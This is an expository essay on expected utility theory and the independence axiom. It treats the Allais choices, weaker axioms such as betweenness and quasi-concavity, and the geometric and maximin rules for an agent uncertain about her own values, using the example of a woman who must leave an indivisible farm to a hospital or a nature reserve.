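# The independence axiom and agents that are uncertain about their own values

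## Lotteries, the independence axiom and uncertainty about values

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice between risky options. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks options by the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities. One of its assumptions, the independence axiom, implies that a random mixture of two options is never better than both. Decision theorists have argued about the axiom since the early 1950s, mostly over gambles for money. A separate dispute concerns agents who do not know which of several values is the right one to pursue. Such an agent may have a reason to toss a coin that an ordinary gambler lacks.

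Suppose a woman writing her will can leave her farm, which she cannot divide, to a hospital (option A) or to a nature reserve (option B). She is unsure whether human welfare or wild nature is what matters here, and thinks the two equally likely. If human welfare is what matters, A is the best option and B is worthless; if wild nature is, the reverse is true. Choosing either option outright gives everything to one value and nothing to the other, while tossing a fair coin gives each value an even chance. She might toss a coin only because she is indifferent between A and B, and expected utility theory allows this. But she might also think the toss better than either gift, and be willing to pay a small fee for it. She would then have a strict preference for mixing, meaning that she ranks some mixture of A and B above both, and the independence axiom rules this out.

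### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a sure outcome is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1. Given lotteries A and B and a probability p, the mixture pA + (1−p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise. The woman's coin toss is ½A + ½B.

Only final probabilities matter in the theory, so a toss that leads to a second gamble is equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall odds. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, a history of the best-known objection to the theory, points out that this is a separate assumption, which some agents may be unwilling to make. Anything the woman feels about the toss, such as relief or shame, therefore has to be included in the description of the outcomes. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, makes the same stipulation for fear and regret.

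The axioms take their name from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who put expected utility on an axiomatic footing in the 1947 edition of their book on game theory. The usual modern list has four:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other, meaning that it ranks that one at least as high. If the weak preference runs both ways, the two are equally good.
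2. Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, it weakly prefers A to C.
3. Continuity: if the agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: the agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when it weakly prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C, for every lottery C and every p above 0.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

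Carlsmith gives a short version of the proof for a finite number of outcomes. The best outcome is assigned utility 1 and the worst utility 0. By continuity, any outcome in between is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. In his example, the best world is full of puppies and the worst is full of mud. If a world of frogs is as good as an 80% chance of puppies and a 20% chance of mud, and a world of flowers is as good as a 10% chance of puppies and a 90% chance of mud, then frogs have utility 0.8 and flowers 0.1. Independence permits replacing each prize in a lottery with an equally good gamble, so a lottery with a 30% chance of frogs and a 70% chance of flowers is as good as a gamble with a 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 chance of puppies. The lottery therefore has utility 0.31, the probability-weighted average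 of 0.8 and 0.1. Without independence, the replacement isn't justified, and there is no reason to expect the lottery's utility to equal this average.

The 1947 text did not list independence as a separate axiom. According to Mongin, the condition emerged gradually after the war in the work of other authors. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which presents a machine-checked proof of the theorem, describes independence as central to the theory and often its most controversial part.

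### Why a mixture never beats both options

Write U for an agent's expected utility. Then

U(pA + (1−p)B) = p·U(A) + (1−p)·U(B).

Economists call this linearity in the probabilities, and Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, notes that it is equivalent to the independence axiom. The right-hand side is an average of two numbers, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. If A and B are equally good, every mixture of them is just as good.

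The axioms also imply, without any utility function, that the agent never strictly prefers a mixture of A and B to both A and B. By completeness, the agent weakly prefers A to B or B to A. Suppose it weakly prefers A to B. By independence, mixing the same share of A into both options preserves this preference, so the agent weakly prefers pA + (1−p)A to pA + (1−p)B. Since pA + (1−p)A is just A, the agent weakly prefers A to the mixture. If it instead weakly prefers B to A, the same argument shows that it weakly prefers B to the mixture.

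Machina clearly sets out the usual defence of independence, which is an argument about timing. Before a coin is flipped, an agent chooses whether it will get A or B if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent gets C whatever it chose. The choice therefore matters only on heads, where the agent is simply choosing between A and B, so it seems irrational to choose differently than it would have without the coin.

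In the farm example, suppose the hospital gets the farm on tails, and the woman has to decide who gets it on heads. If she ranks the two gifts equally, the timing argument implies that it cannot matter which one she picks for heads. A woman who prefers the toss would reject this step. She thinks the nature reserve should get the farm on heads because the hospital already gets it on tails, and that what is best on heads depends on what happens on tails. The defender of independence replies that only one side will ever come up. Much of the later argument about mixing concerns whether that reply is good enough when the two sides serve different values.

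### The probability triangle

Machina uses a diagram that makes the difference between linear and non-linear preferences easy to see. It shows lotteries over three outcomes, a worst, a middle and a best. The horizontal axis is the probability of the worst outcome and the vertical axis is the probability of the best; the middle outcome has the remaining probability. Every lottery over the three outcomes is then a point in a right-angled triangle. The bottom left corner is the middle outcome for certain, the bottom right corner is the worst for certain, and the top corner is the best for certain. Moving up or to the left always makes a lottery better.

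An indifference curve joins lotteries that are equally good. For an expected utility maximiser with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the worst, middle and best outcomes, each curve is a straight line with slope (u₂ − u₁)/(u₃ − u₂). The slope is the same throughout the triangle, so the lines are parallel, and any one of them is enough to determine the agent's preferences over the whole triangle. The lines are steeper the more the agent dislikes risk.

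In this picture, all the mixtures of two lotteries lie on the straight segment between their two points. If both points are on the same indifference curve and the curve is straight, the segment runs along it and every mixture is exactly as good as the two lotteries. If the curve bows towards the lower right, the worse side, the segment passes above and to the left of it, so mixtures are better than both lotteries. If the curve bows the other way, mixtures are worse than both. An agent therefore strictly prefers mixing equally good lotteries only if the indifference curve bows towards the worse side.

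### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the standard counterexample to independence in 1952. It consists of two choices, with prizes given here in millions of francs, as Mongin reports them.

| | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 for certain | 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89, 0 with probability 0.01 |
| Second choice | 100 with probability 0.11, 0 with probability 0.89 | 500 with probability 0.10, 0 with probability 0.90 |

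Many people take the certain 100 in the first choice and the chance of 500 in the second. No utility function fits both choices. The first requires u(100) to exceed 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0). Subtracting 0.89·u(100) from each side leaves 0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0). The second choice, after subtracting 0.89·u(0) from each side, requires the opposite inequality.

Independence is the axiom that the Allais preferences violate. Let L be a gamble that pays 500 with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. In both choices, the agent decides whether to receive 100 or L with probability 11%. With the remaining 89% probability, it receives the same amount whichever option it takes, which is 100 in the first choice and 0 in the second. Under independence, this common 89% should not affect the agent's preference between 100 and L, but for people with the Allais preferences it does.

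Whether these choices are a mistake is disputed. Mongin argues that Allais meant his example as a claim about what a rational and very prudent person may choose, and that economists only later came to treat it chiefly as an experimental finding about actual people. Machina recounts that the statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility, made the Allais choices himself when he first saw the problem, but decided on reflection that he had been wrong. The online essay *On The Independence Axiom* defends the pattern as rational, arguing that the common 89% provides a guaranteed floor in the first choice but not in the second, so a person who looks at the whole package has reason to treat the two choices differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes such cases as involving complementarities between the possible outcomes of a lottery.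 The woman with the farm also appeals to a complementarity, but between values rather than sums of money.

The resemblance is limited, because an agent can have the Allais preferences without ever preferring a mixture to both of its ingredients. In the triangle, the certain 100 is the bottom left corner, and its rival lies 0.01 to the right and 0.10 up, so the segment between them has slope 10. The segment for the second choice, further to the right, also has slope 10. An agent with parallel indifference lines steeper than 10 would prefer the safer option both times, and one with flatter parallel lines would prefer the riskier option both times. The Allais preferences need lines steeper than 10 on the left and flatter than 10 on the right, a pattern that Machina calls fanning out. The lines can fan out and still be straight if they all radiate from a single point well below the triangle,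 with slope 15 at the first pair and 5 at the second. The segment between any two lotteries then either crosses the lines in one direction only or lies along one of them, so every mixture ranks between its two ingredients or level with them. Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, replaced independence with a weaker axiom of roughly this kind. Laboratory evidence that people make the Allais choices therefore counts against independence as a description of behaviour, but it doesn't show whether anyone wants to toss a coin.

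### Uncertainty about values

Value uncertainty is uncertainty about what is worth pursuing. A value hypothesis is a candidate answer to that question, represented by its own utility function, and a credence is the probability the agent gives to a hypothesis. The woman has two value hypotheses and a credence of one half in each. Most of the philosophical literature deals with the moral case. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, model a decision-maker who has credences in several moral theories, each of which ranks options by choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing them. Doubt about a single question, such as whether killing is morally equivalent to letting die, can be enough to produce two hypotheses, so the theories need not be complete systems. Value uncertainty can also be non-moral, as when a person is unsure how much solitude is worth to her.

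Uncertainty about values differs from uncertainty about facts, although the two often occur together. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Alice can spend £20 on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows these facts but doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and more data about bed nets would not help her find out.

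Value uncertainty is also different from disagreement between people. If two heirs want different things done with the farm, and each is sure of being right, a coin toss might be fair to both because each has a claim and one of them has to lose. The woman writing her will is the only person involved, and she is unsure of her own values. If she leaves the farm to the hospital, there is no second person who can complain that wild nature had no chance. Anyone who extends the fairness argument from heirs to hypotheses has to explain what takes the place of the person with a claim.

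The theorem fixes each utility function only up to the choice of zero and unit, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one person's utilities can't be compared with another's without further assumptions. The same is true of utilities under two value hypotheses. Assigning the hospital a value of 1 if human welfare matters and the reserve a value of 1 if wild nature does, as in the farm example below, assumes a common scale.

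If the value question is unresolved, the agent may have to act before it is settled, as a government does when it sets a carbon tax without knowing how to weigh future people against present ones, or the question may never be settled. Delay can help if the agent might learn which hypothesis is right and then act on it, but it has no such benefit if the question will never be settled. MacAskill and colleagues expect no early answer to the hard moral questions and conclude that people need some way of acting without one.

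Uncertainty about values does not by itself violate independence. MacAskill and colleagues defend, as a default, treating it much like uncertainty about facts, by weighting the expected utility under each hypothesis by the agent's credence in that hypothesis and adding the results. Suppose the hospital gets the farm with probability p. The expected utility is then p if human welfare is what matters and 1 − p if wild nature is. With credences of one half, the weighted sum is ½ for every p, so the toss is exactly as good as either gift. If the woman's credence in human welfare rises to 0.6, the sum becomes 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1, and she should give the farm to the hospital without a toss. If she instead ranks lotteries by their expected utility under whichever hypothesis rates them lower, each outright gift scores 0 and the fair coin toss scores ½. This violates independence,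 which requires the toss to be exactly as good as the two gifts when they are equally good.

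## Theorems on weaker axioms: betweenness and quasi-concavity

The woman who thinks a coin toss better than either gift has to reject independence, but she can keep part of it. Decision theorists have mostly studied two weaker axioms. Betweenness requires a mixture to rank between the two options it combines. If an agent strictly prefers A to B, then for every p strictly between 0 and 1 it strictly prefers A to pA + (1−p)B, and strictly prefers that mixture to B. If A and B are equally good, every mixture of them is just as good. Quasi-concavity requires only that a mixture is never worse than the worse of the two options. The woman can accept quasi-concavity but not betweenness, because she ranks the coin toss above both gifts.

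### The order of strength

Independence implies betweenness, which in turn implies quasi-concavity, but neither converse holds. Suppose an agent strictly prefers A to B, and let 0 < p < 1. By independence, mixing the same share of B into both keeps the preference, so pA + (1−p)B is better than pB + (1−p)B, which is B. Mixing the same share of A into both shows in the same way that A is better than pA + (1−p)B. The mixture therefore ranks between A and B, as betweenness requires. Quasi-concavity follows because anything that ranks between A and B is at least as good as the worse of them.

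An agent can satisfy betweenness but violate independence. In one example, the agent scores the three Allais prizes 0 for nothing, 0.8 for 100 million and 1 for 500 million. It values a lottery by its average score, but counts the probability of getting nothing three times and divides by the total of the counted probabilities. The certain 100 million then has value 0.8, and the alternative has value (0.89 × 0.8 + 0.10)/(0.03 + 0.89 + 0.10), about 0.796. In the second choice, the 11% chance of 100 million has value about 0.032 and the 10% chance of 500 million about 0.036. The agent therefore makes both Allais choices, which violates independence. The value of any mixture of lotteries is an average of their values with positive weights, so the mixture ranks between them, as betweenness requires.

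The maximin rule in the farm example satisfies quasi-concavity but not betweenness. Under this rule, a lottery that gives the hospital the farm with probability p has a value equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p. This value rises until p = ½ and then falls, so no mixture is worse than both of its ingredients, but the fair toss is better than either outright gift. A woman who used the larger of p and 1 − p instead would value each gift at 1 and the toss at ½, so she would prefer either gift to the toss. Her preferences are quasi-convex, meaning that a mixture is never better than both of its ingredients. Betweenness implies both quasi-concavity and quasi-convexity.

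### Opposite uses of "convex" and "concave"

Economists call an agent's preferences convex when they are quasi-concave in the sense used here. "Convex" describes the set of options at least as good as a given one, which contains the whole segment between any two of its members. De Giorgi and Mahmoud (2016) state in *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* that preferences are convex if and only if the utility function that represents them is quasi-concave. "Convex preferences" and "quasi-convex preferences" therefore describe opposite attitudes to a coin toss.

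"Mixing" is ambiguous too, and De Giorgi and Mahmoud distinguish two meanings. An investor who puts half her money into each of two shares receives the average of their payoffs whatever happens, whereas one who tosses a coin between the shares receives the full payoff of one of them. An expected utility maximiser whose utility for money flattens out as she gets richer has a reason to split her money between two equally good shares, but no reason to toss a coin between them, because her preferences are linear in the probabilities. An agent can therefore be risk averse without having a taste for tossing a coin, and vice versa.

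### Three replacements for independence

Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, replaced independence with the assumption that a smooth (differentiable) function of the probabilities represents the agent's preferences. Near any given lottery, this function is approximately linear, and a linear function of the probabilities is an expected utility. The agent therefore has a local utility function over outcomes at each lottery, which predicts how the agent responds to small changes in that lottery. Bardsley (1993), in *Local utility functions*, points out that the local utility function does not stay the same under large changes in risk.

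In the farm example, the function p(1 − p) ranks the woman's lotteries exactly as the maximin rule does, and its slope is 1 − 2p. When the hospital has a 20% chance, its local utility exceeds the reserve's by 0.6, and she would accept a small shift of probability towards it. At 80% the difference is −0.6, and at 50% it is zero. For small changes she behaves like an expected utility maximiser, but with a different utility function at each point.

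Much of standard risk theory still holds after this change. For example, if every local utility function for money is concave, the agent dislikes any increase in risk that leaves the average payoff unchanged. *Local Utility and Multivariate Risk Aversion* extends this result to outcomes with several dimensions. But smoothness does not determine which way the indifference curves bend, so it neither requires nor rules out a preference for tossing a coin.

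Betweenness does settle the matter, since it makes the indifference curves in the probability triangle straight. They need not be parallel, and Dekel built a utility representation from them one line at a time. Take a single indifference line, ignore the others, and draw lines parallel to it across the whole triangle. These parallels are the indifference lines of some expected utility maximiser, whose utility function gives the worst outcome 0 and the best outcome 1. Use that function only for lotteries on the original line, and repeat the construction for every other line. This produces a utility function u(x, v) that depends on the outcome x and also on the level v of the line. The value V of a lottery is the solution of

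Σ p(x)·u(x, V) = V.

Economists call this an implicit representation because V appears on both sides. For the agent with the Allais scores above, the utility of 100 million is about 0.92 on the line through the certain 100 million and about 0.81 on the lines near the second pair of gambles. The slope is 12 on the first line and a little over 4 on the others, so the lines fan out as the Allais choices require.

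Dekel credits the economist Chew Soo Hong with the betweenness axiom and with independently deriving a closely related representation. Dekel also shows that betweenness and Machina's smoothness are different requirements. He constructs a set of straight indifference lines that no differentiable function can represent, so Machina's theorems do not automatically apply to every betweenness preference. Some of those theorems still have counterparts under betweenness. For example, if u(x, v) is concave in money at every level v, the agent is risk averse.

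Chew, Epstein and Segal, in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility* (1991), went beyond betweenness to functions that are quadratic in the probabilities. A quadratic function has the form

V = Σ Σ p(x)·p(y)·φ(x, y),

which is the average score of two independent draws from the lottery, with φ giving the score for each pair. If a pair of different gifts scores 1 and a pair of identical gifts scores 0, the woman's lottery has value 2p(1 − p), and she prefers the fair toss. If the scores are reversed, she prefers either outright gift to any toss. Between two equally good lotteries, V follows a parabola with ends of equal height, so the mixture with share p is exactly as good as the one with share 1 − p. A quadratic agent that likes to toss between two equally good options therefore likes a fair coin best, which quasi-concavity alone does not imply.

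Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, notes that quadratic functions of either kind can account for most of the violations of independence known at the time, so experimenters have to test betweenness directly.

### What follows when quasi-concavity replaces independence

Suppose an agent satisfies the first three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity and continuity), with quasi-concavity in place of independence. For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, these four assumptions guarantee a quasi-concave utility function.

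The first three axioms alone don't guarantee a utility function, because the continuity axiom only weakly constrains how lotteries are ranked, even those on the segment between two others. With only two outcomes, a lottery is a single number p. Suppose two lotteries belong to the same group if their numbers differ by a rational number, and all lotteries in a group are equally good. Suppose also that the groups are ranked in a well-ordering, an order in which every non-empty collection has a lowest member. Every interval contains members of every group, so the continuity axiom holds. But each group, except possibly a last one, has an immediate successor, and a utility function would have to leave a gap between their values. These gaps wouldn't overlap, so each would contain a different rational number. There are uncountably many groups and only countably many rational numbers, so no utility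 function exists.

Quasi-concavity excludes cases of this sort, and the proof runs as follows.

1. There is a worst lottery. Every lottery is a mixture of sure outcomes, so by repeated use of quasi-concavity it is at least as good as the worst of them. Call that sure outcome W.
2. There is a best lottery D, which need not be a sure outcome. A sequence of ever better lotteries has to accumulate somewhere, say at L. Suppose some lottery A is better than L and something else is better still. Quasi-concavity yields a segment that ends at L and on which every other lottery is better than A. By the continuity axiom the segment has to contain a lottery exactly as good as A, and it contains none. So L is at least as good as every lottery that has something above it, and either L or some other lottery is best.
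3. Preference never falls on the way from W to D. If a lottery on this segment were worse than one that comes before it, it would be a mixture of that earlier lottery and D while being worse than both.
4. By continuity, every lottery is exactly as good as some point on the segment from W to D. The position of that point, as a fraction of the way from W to D, is the lottery's utility. If several points qualify, they form an interval, and its midpoint will do.

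For the woman using the maximin rule, W can be the outright gift to the reserve, and D is the fair coin toss. A lottery that gives the hospital a 30% chance lies 60% of the way from W to D, so its utility is 0.6. A 70% chance is equally good, so its utility is also 0.6. The von Neumann–Morgenstern construction measures lotteries against gambles between the worst and best outcomes, while this one needs the best lottery, which for her is the coin toss.

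The resulting function need not be continuous. For example, an agent might care only that the reserve has some chance of getting the gift. It then ranks the certain gift to the hospital below everything else and treats all other lotteries as equally good. These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, quasi-concavity and the continuity axiom. Continuity holds because there are only two levels of preference, so any lottery ranked between two others is as good as one of them. But as the hospital's chance rises, utility stays constant until it drops at 100%, whatever numbers represent the two levels.

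One way to exclude this example is to require that whenever A is better than B, some lottery ranks strictly between them. A stricter form of quasi-concavity may also seem natural. It requires that if A is better than B, then any mixture with a positive share of A is better than B. Given the in-between requirement and the first three axioms, the strict form implies the ordinary one. Suppose A is at least as good as B, but some mixture C of the two is worse than B. Then some lottery E on the segment from B to C ranks strictly between them. C is a mixture of A and E, and A is better than E, so the strict form implies that C is better than E, which contradicts E ranking above C.

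### Why the function need not be concave

Concavity is a stronger condition than quasi-concavity. It requires the utility of a mixture of two lotteries to be at least the average of their utilities, weighted by their shares in the mixture, whereas quasi-concavity only requires it to be at least the lower of the two. The difference matters when a taste for mixing is interpreted as uncertainty about one's own utility, because a continuous concave function is the lower envelope of a family of linear functions, each of which is an expected utility.

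All the assumptions so far, including the strict form and the in-between requirement, still don't guarantee a concave utility function. A counterexample needs only two outcomes. Let x be the probability of the first, and rank lotteries by

u(x) = ½ − (x − ⅓)³(x − ⅔).

This function rises until x = 7/12 and then falls. Its slope is also zero at x = ⅓, where the cubed term vanishes, and it has the same value there as at x = ⅔. So the agent is indifferent between the lotteries at ⅓ and ⅔ but strictly prefers a mixture of them, and its favourite is at x = 7/12 rather than halfway between the two.

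Moving from ⅓ up to ⅓ + t improves the lottery by about t³/3. On the other side of the peak, a step down from ⅔ of about 9t³ brings the same improvement. If t is 0.01, the matching step is 0.000009. If a concave function v gave the same ranking, it would still be increasing at ⅓ towards a higher peak, so concavity would make its gain over the step t at least some fixed multiple of t. It would then have to fall by the same amount over the last 9t³ before ⅔. As t shrinks, the slope of that descent exceeds any bound. A concave function must continue to descend at least as steeply from there on, so its value at x = 1 would have to be minus infinity.

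A strictly increasing transformation of a utility function preserves the ranking, and therefore quasi-concavity, but not necessarily concavity. Concavity depends on the sizes of utility differences, which a ranking doesn't determine. A transformation that makes the function concave in one region can make it non-concave in another. To find out whether any transformation makes it concave everywhere, one has to compare the spacing of the indifference curves across all regions.

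The question of which quasi-concave functions an increasing transformation can make concave is older than the search for alternatives to independence. Connell and Rasmusen, in *Concavifying the Quasiconcave* (2017), trace it to the probabilist Bruno de Finetti and the geometer Werner Fenchel, who asked it around the middle of the twentieth century. Fenchel's example of a function that can't be made concave this way is f(x, y) = y + √(x + y²). The points where f equals c satisfy x = c² − 2cy, so the level curves are straight lines whose direction changes with c.

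Two neighbouring lines of this kind are closer together at one end than at the other. Consider a straight path from the lower line at the wide end to the upper line at the narrow end. The midpoint of the path is half as far from the lower line as the endpoint is, but the gap between the lines is wider at the midpoint. Utility has therefore risen by less than half of its total gain by the midpoint, and concavity requires at least half. The agent with the Allais scores also has straight indifference lines that fan out, so it has no concave utility function either. Betweenness therefore does not guarantee a concave utility function, even though it is much stronger than quasi-concavity.

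Connell and Rasmusen give an exact test for continuous functions of one variable that rise and then fall. The test matches each point on one side of the peak with the equally good point on the other side. Neither this matching nor its inverse may stretch small distances by an unbounded factor, and a further condition limits how erratically the stretching varies. The function u above fails because the matching stretches a distance of 9t³ to t, and the factor 1/(9t²) grows without bound as t approaches 0.

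For preferences over many goods, Yakar Kannai's *Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions* (1977) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a concave utility function to represent them. In *The Axiom for Concavifiable Preference in View of Alt's Theory*, Hosoya (2021) considers this condition hard to check and too complicated to interpret economically, whereas continuity and quasi-concavity have a plain meaning as properties of a ranking. *Demand properties of concavifiable preferences* derives a series of partial conditions on behaviour. Each is necessary, and each quantitatively strengthens a standard consistency requirement on a consumer's purchases.

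The obstacle comes from infinitely fine comparisons, as the shrinking steps in the example suggest. *Remarks concerning concave utility functions on finite sets* (Kannai, 2005) constructs concave utility functions for convex preferences over finitely many options. *Non-standard concave utility functions* (Kannai, 1992) shows that every reasonable convex preference has a concave utility function if utilities may take values in a number system that includes infinitely small and infinitely large numbers. An agent's choices among a finite list of lotteries could therefore never reveal that it lacks a concave utility function. The difference between quasi-concavity and concavity matters much less for predicting an agent's choices than for proving theorems and interpreting preferences.

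### Mixed strategies in games

Game theorists have their own reason to care about quasi-concavity. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; Row wins if the coins match and Column wins if they don't. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. If both toss their coins instead, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if the players maximise expected utility and may randomise.

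Nash's existence proof relied on preferences that are linear in the probabilities, but continuous and quasi-concave preferences suffice. Once Column's strategy is fixed, showing heads gives Row one lottery, showing tails gives Row another, and randomising gives a mixture of the two. If two of these mixtures are best replies, quasi-concavity makes every mixture between them a best reply too, so the set of best replies is convex, as the proof requires. Crawford points out that von Neumann's 1928 theorem on two-person zero-sum games assumed no more than quasi-concavity.

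With quasi-convex preferences, an equilibrium may not exist. Crawford's example is matching pennies with unequal stakes, where Column pays Row 2 if both show heads, 1 if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. If both players care only about expected money, each shows heads with probability ⅓ in equilibrium. Heads then gives Row a ⅓ chance of 2, and tails gives Row a ⅔ chance of 1, so Row is willing to randomise. If Row instead has strictly quasi-convex preferences, Row always picks one side outright, because even when the two lotteries are equally good, Row finds any mixture of them worse. Column's best reply is to show the other side for certain, but Row then wants to switch, so no pair of strategies, mixed or pure, is an equilibrium.

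This result does not apply to ordinary matching pennies, where the stakes are equal. If each player tosses a fair coin, neither can change the odds of winning by playing differently, so even a player who dislikes mixtures gains nothing by switching. Crawford uses a result of von Neumann and Morgenstern to argue that such games are extremely rare, because every payoff must appear equally often in each row and column of the payoff table.

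Crawford's solution is to treat the probabilities as the players' beliefs. In what he calls an equilibrium in beliefs, Column is uncertain which side Row will show, and assigns positive probability only to sides that are best replies for Row, given what Row believes about Column. Row may know which side it will be. Such an equilibrium exists in every finite game whose players have continuous preferences and full information about the game. To prove this, Crawford replaces each player's preferences with quasi-concave ones, expanding each set of preferred strategies just enough to make it convex, and then applies the usual existence theorem. When preferences are already quasi-concave, the equilibria in beliefs are exactly the Nash equilibria.

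A strictly quasi-concave player can also have a positive reason to randomise, because it may prefer tossing a coin to choosing either side. But it may also prefer one side to the other, and could then be tempted to ignore a coin that lands the wrong way. Crawford therefore assumes that players can commit themselves to abide by the outcome. This assumption makes no difference to an expected utility maximiser, which only randomises between options it ranks equally, and so is indifferent in a mixed equilibrium between tossing the coin and choosing a side.

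## Theorems that link mixing to uncertainty about one's own values

Quasi-concavity allows the woman with the farm to prefer a coin toss but doesn't explain why she would. Three theorems suggest a reason by showing that an agent with suitable quasi-concave preferences chooses as if it had several utility functions and judged each lottery by the least favourable of them. An agent that is unsure of its own values might choose this way, but whether it prefers a coin toss depends on how it combines its value hypotheses.

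### One example under three rules

Suppose the woman now leans towards human welfare, with a credence of 0.6 against 0.4 for wild nature. She also thinks that neither gift would be worthless under the other value, since people would visit the reserve and the hospital would keep some of the woods. If human welfare is what matters (value 1), the hospital (A) has utility 1 and the reserve (B) has utility 0.2. If wild nature is what matters (value 2), A has utility 0.2 and B has utility 1. A lottery that gives the hospital the farm with probability p has these expected utilities:

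E₁ = p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p under value 1

E₂ = 0.2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.8p under value 2

The linear rule weights them by credence and adds them:

0.6·E₁ + 0.4·E₂ = 0.52 + 0.16p.

This increases with p, so she should give the farm to the hospital outright, which scores 0.68. Giving it to the reserve scores 0.52, and every toss scores something in between.

The geometric rule raises E₁ and E₂ to the powers of her credences and multiplies the results, so a lottery's score is E₁^0.6 · E₂^0.4. The best p also maximises the logarithm of the score, 0.6·log E₁ + 0.4·log E₂. Its slope in p is 0.48/E₁ − 0.32/E₂, which is zero when E₁ is 1.5 times E₂. Since E₁ and E₂ add up to 1.2, this happens at E₁ = 0.72 and E₂ = 0.48, where p = 0.65. She should therefore choose the lottery that gives the hospital a 65% chance.

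The maximin rule takes the smaller of E₁ and E₂. As p rises, E₁ rises and E₂ falls, so the smaller is highest when they are equal, at p = 0.5, where both are 0.6. This calculation does not use the credences.

| | A outright | B outright | Fair coin | A with probability 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility under value 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Expected utility under value 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
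| Linear rule | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Geometric rule | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Maximin rule | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The geometric rule violates independence here. It ranks A above B, so under independence it would also have to rank A above an even mixture of the two. But the mixture scores 0.60 and A scores 0.53.

The geometric rule does not always favour mixing. If her credence in human welfare were above 5/6, it would recommend giving to the hospital outright. If each gift were worthless under the other value, as in the original farm example, the best lottery would give the hospital a chance equal to her credence in human welfare. Mixing can help only where the hypotheses disagree. If both values favoured the hospital, any toss would lower both expected utilities, so none of the three rules would recommend one.

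Tossing makes her less likely, by her own credences, to do the right thing. If she chooses the hospital outright, there is a 60% chance that the farm goes where it is worth most. With the 65% lottery this chance is 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 53%, and with a fair coin it is 50%. The 65% lottery raises expected utility under value 2 from 0.2 to 0.48 and lowers it under value 1 from 1 to 0.72. The gain and the loss are the same size, but the loss falls under the value she finds more credible, so the lottery is worse than the hospital under the linear rule. The lottery is better only if a gain counts for more under a value whose expected utility is low.

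### Transforming expected utilities or outcome utilities

A concave function has this effect, because it rises steeply at low values and more slowly at high ones. Let φ be an increasing concave function and give each lottery the score

0.6·φ(E₁) + 0.4·φ(E₂).

If φ is the logarithm, this is the geometric rule. E₁ and E₂ are linear in the probabilities, so the score is concave in the probabilities, and a mixture of two equally good lotteries is never worse than either one. If φ is strictly concave, the mixture is strictly better whenever the two lotteries differ in expected utility under either hypothesis.

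The agent could also apply the logarithm to the utility of each outcome first and take expectations afterwards. Under value 1 this gives the expectation of log u₁, and under value 2 the expectation of log u₂. Their credence-weighted sum is the expectation of

w = 0.6·log u₁ + 0.4·log u₂,

which is an ordinary utility function on outcomes. An agent that ranks lotteries by the expectation of w is an expected utility maximiser and satisfies independence. Here w(A) = 0.4·log 0.2 = −0.64 and w(B) = 0.6·log 0.2 = −0.97, so a lottery that gives the hospital probability p scores about −0.97 + 0.32p, and the outright gift to the hospital is best.

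| | A outright | B outright | A with probability 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm after the expectation | −0.64 | −0.97 | −0.49 |
| Logarithm before the expectation | −0.64 | −0.97 | −0.76 |

The two procedures agree on every sure outcome, because the expected utility of a sure outcome is its utility. Choices between sure gifts therefore can't show which procedure the woman follows. The procedures can differ only on lotteries, where the logarithm of an average is at least as high as the average of the logarithms.

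Diminishing returns within each value therefore give her no reason to toss a coin, just as diminishing returns to money give a risk-averse investor no reason to toss one. A gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, as the Kelly criterion for sizing bets recommends, still satisfies independence. An agent uncertain about her values will want the toss only if she cares about how well each value does in expectation, before the coin has landed.

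Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, derive a score of this form from axioms, for a problem about people rather than values. An impartial observer ranks social policies without knowing which member of society she will turn out to be. Everyone in the society maximises expected utility, and the observer adopts a person's preferences whenever she is certain of being that person. She also satisfies independence for gambles over who she will be. With a technical condition that rules out unanimous rankings, it follows that she scores a policy L by

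Σ zᵢ·φᵢ(Uᵢ(L)),

where zᵢ is her probability of being person i, Uᵢ(L) is that person's expected utility and φᵢ is an increasing function. Every person satisfies independence, and so does the observer when she is certain who she is. But when she is unsure, she can violate it in ranking policies.

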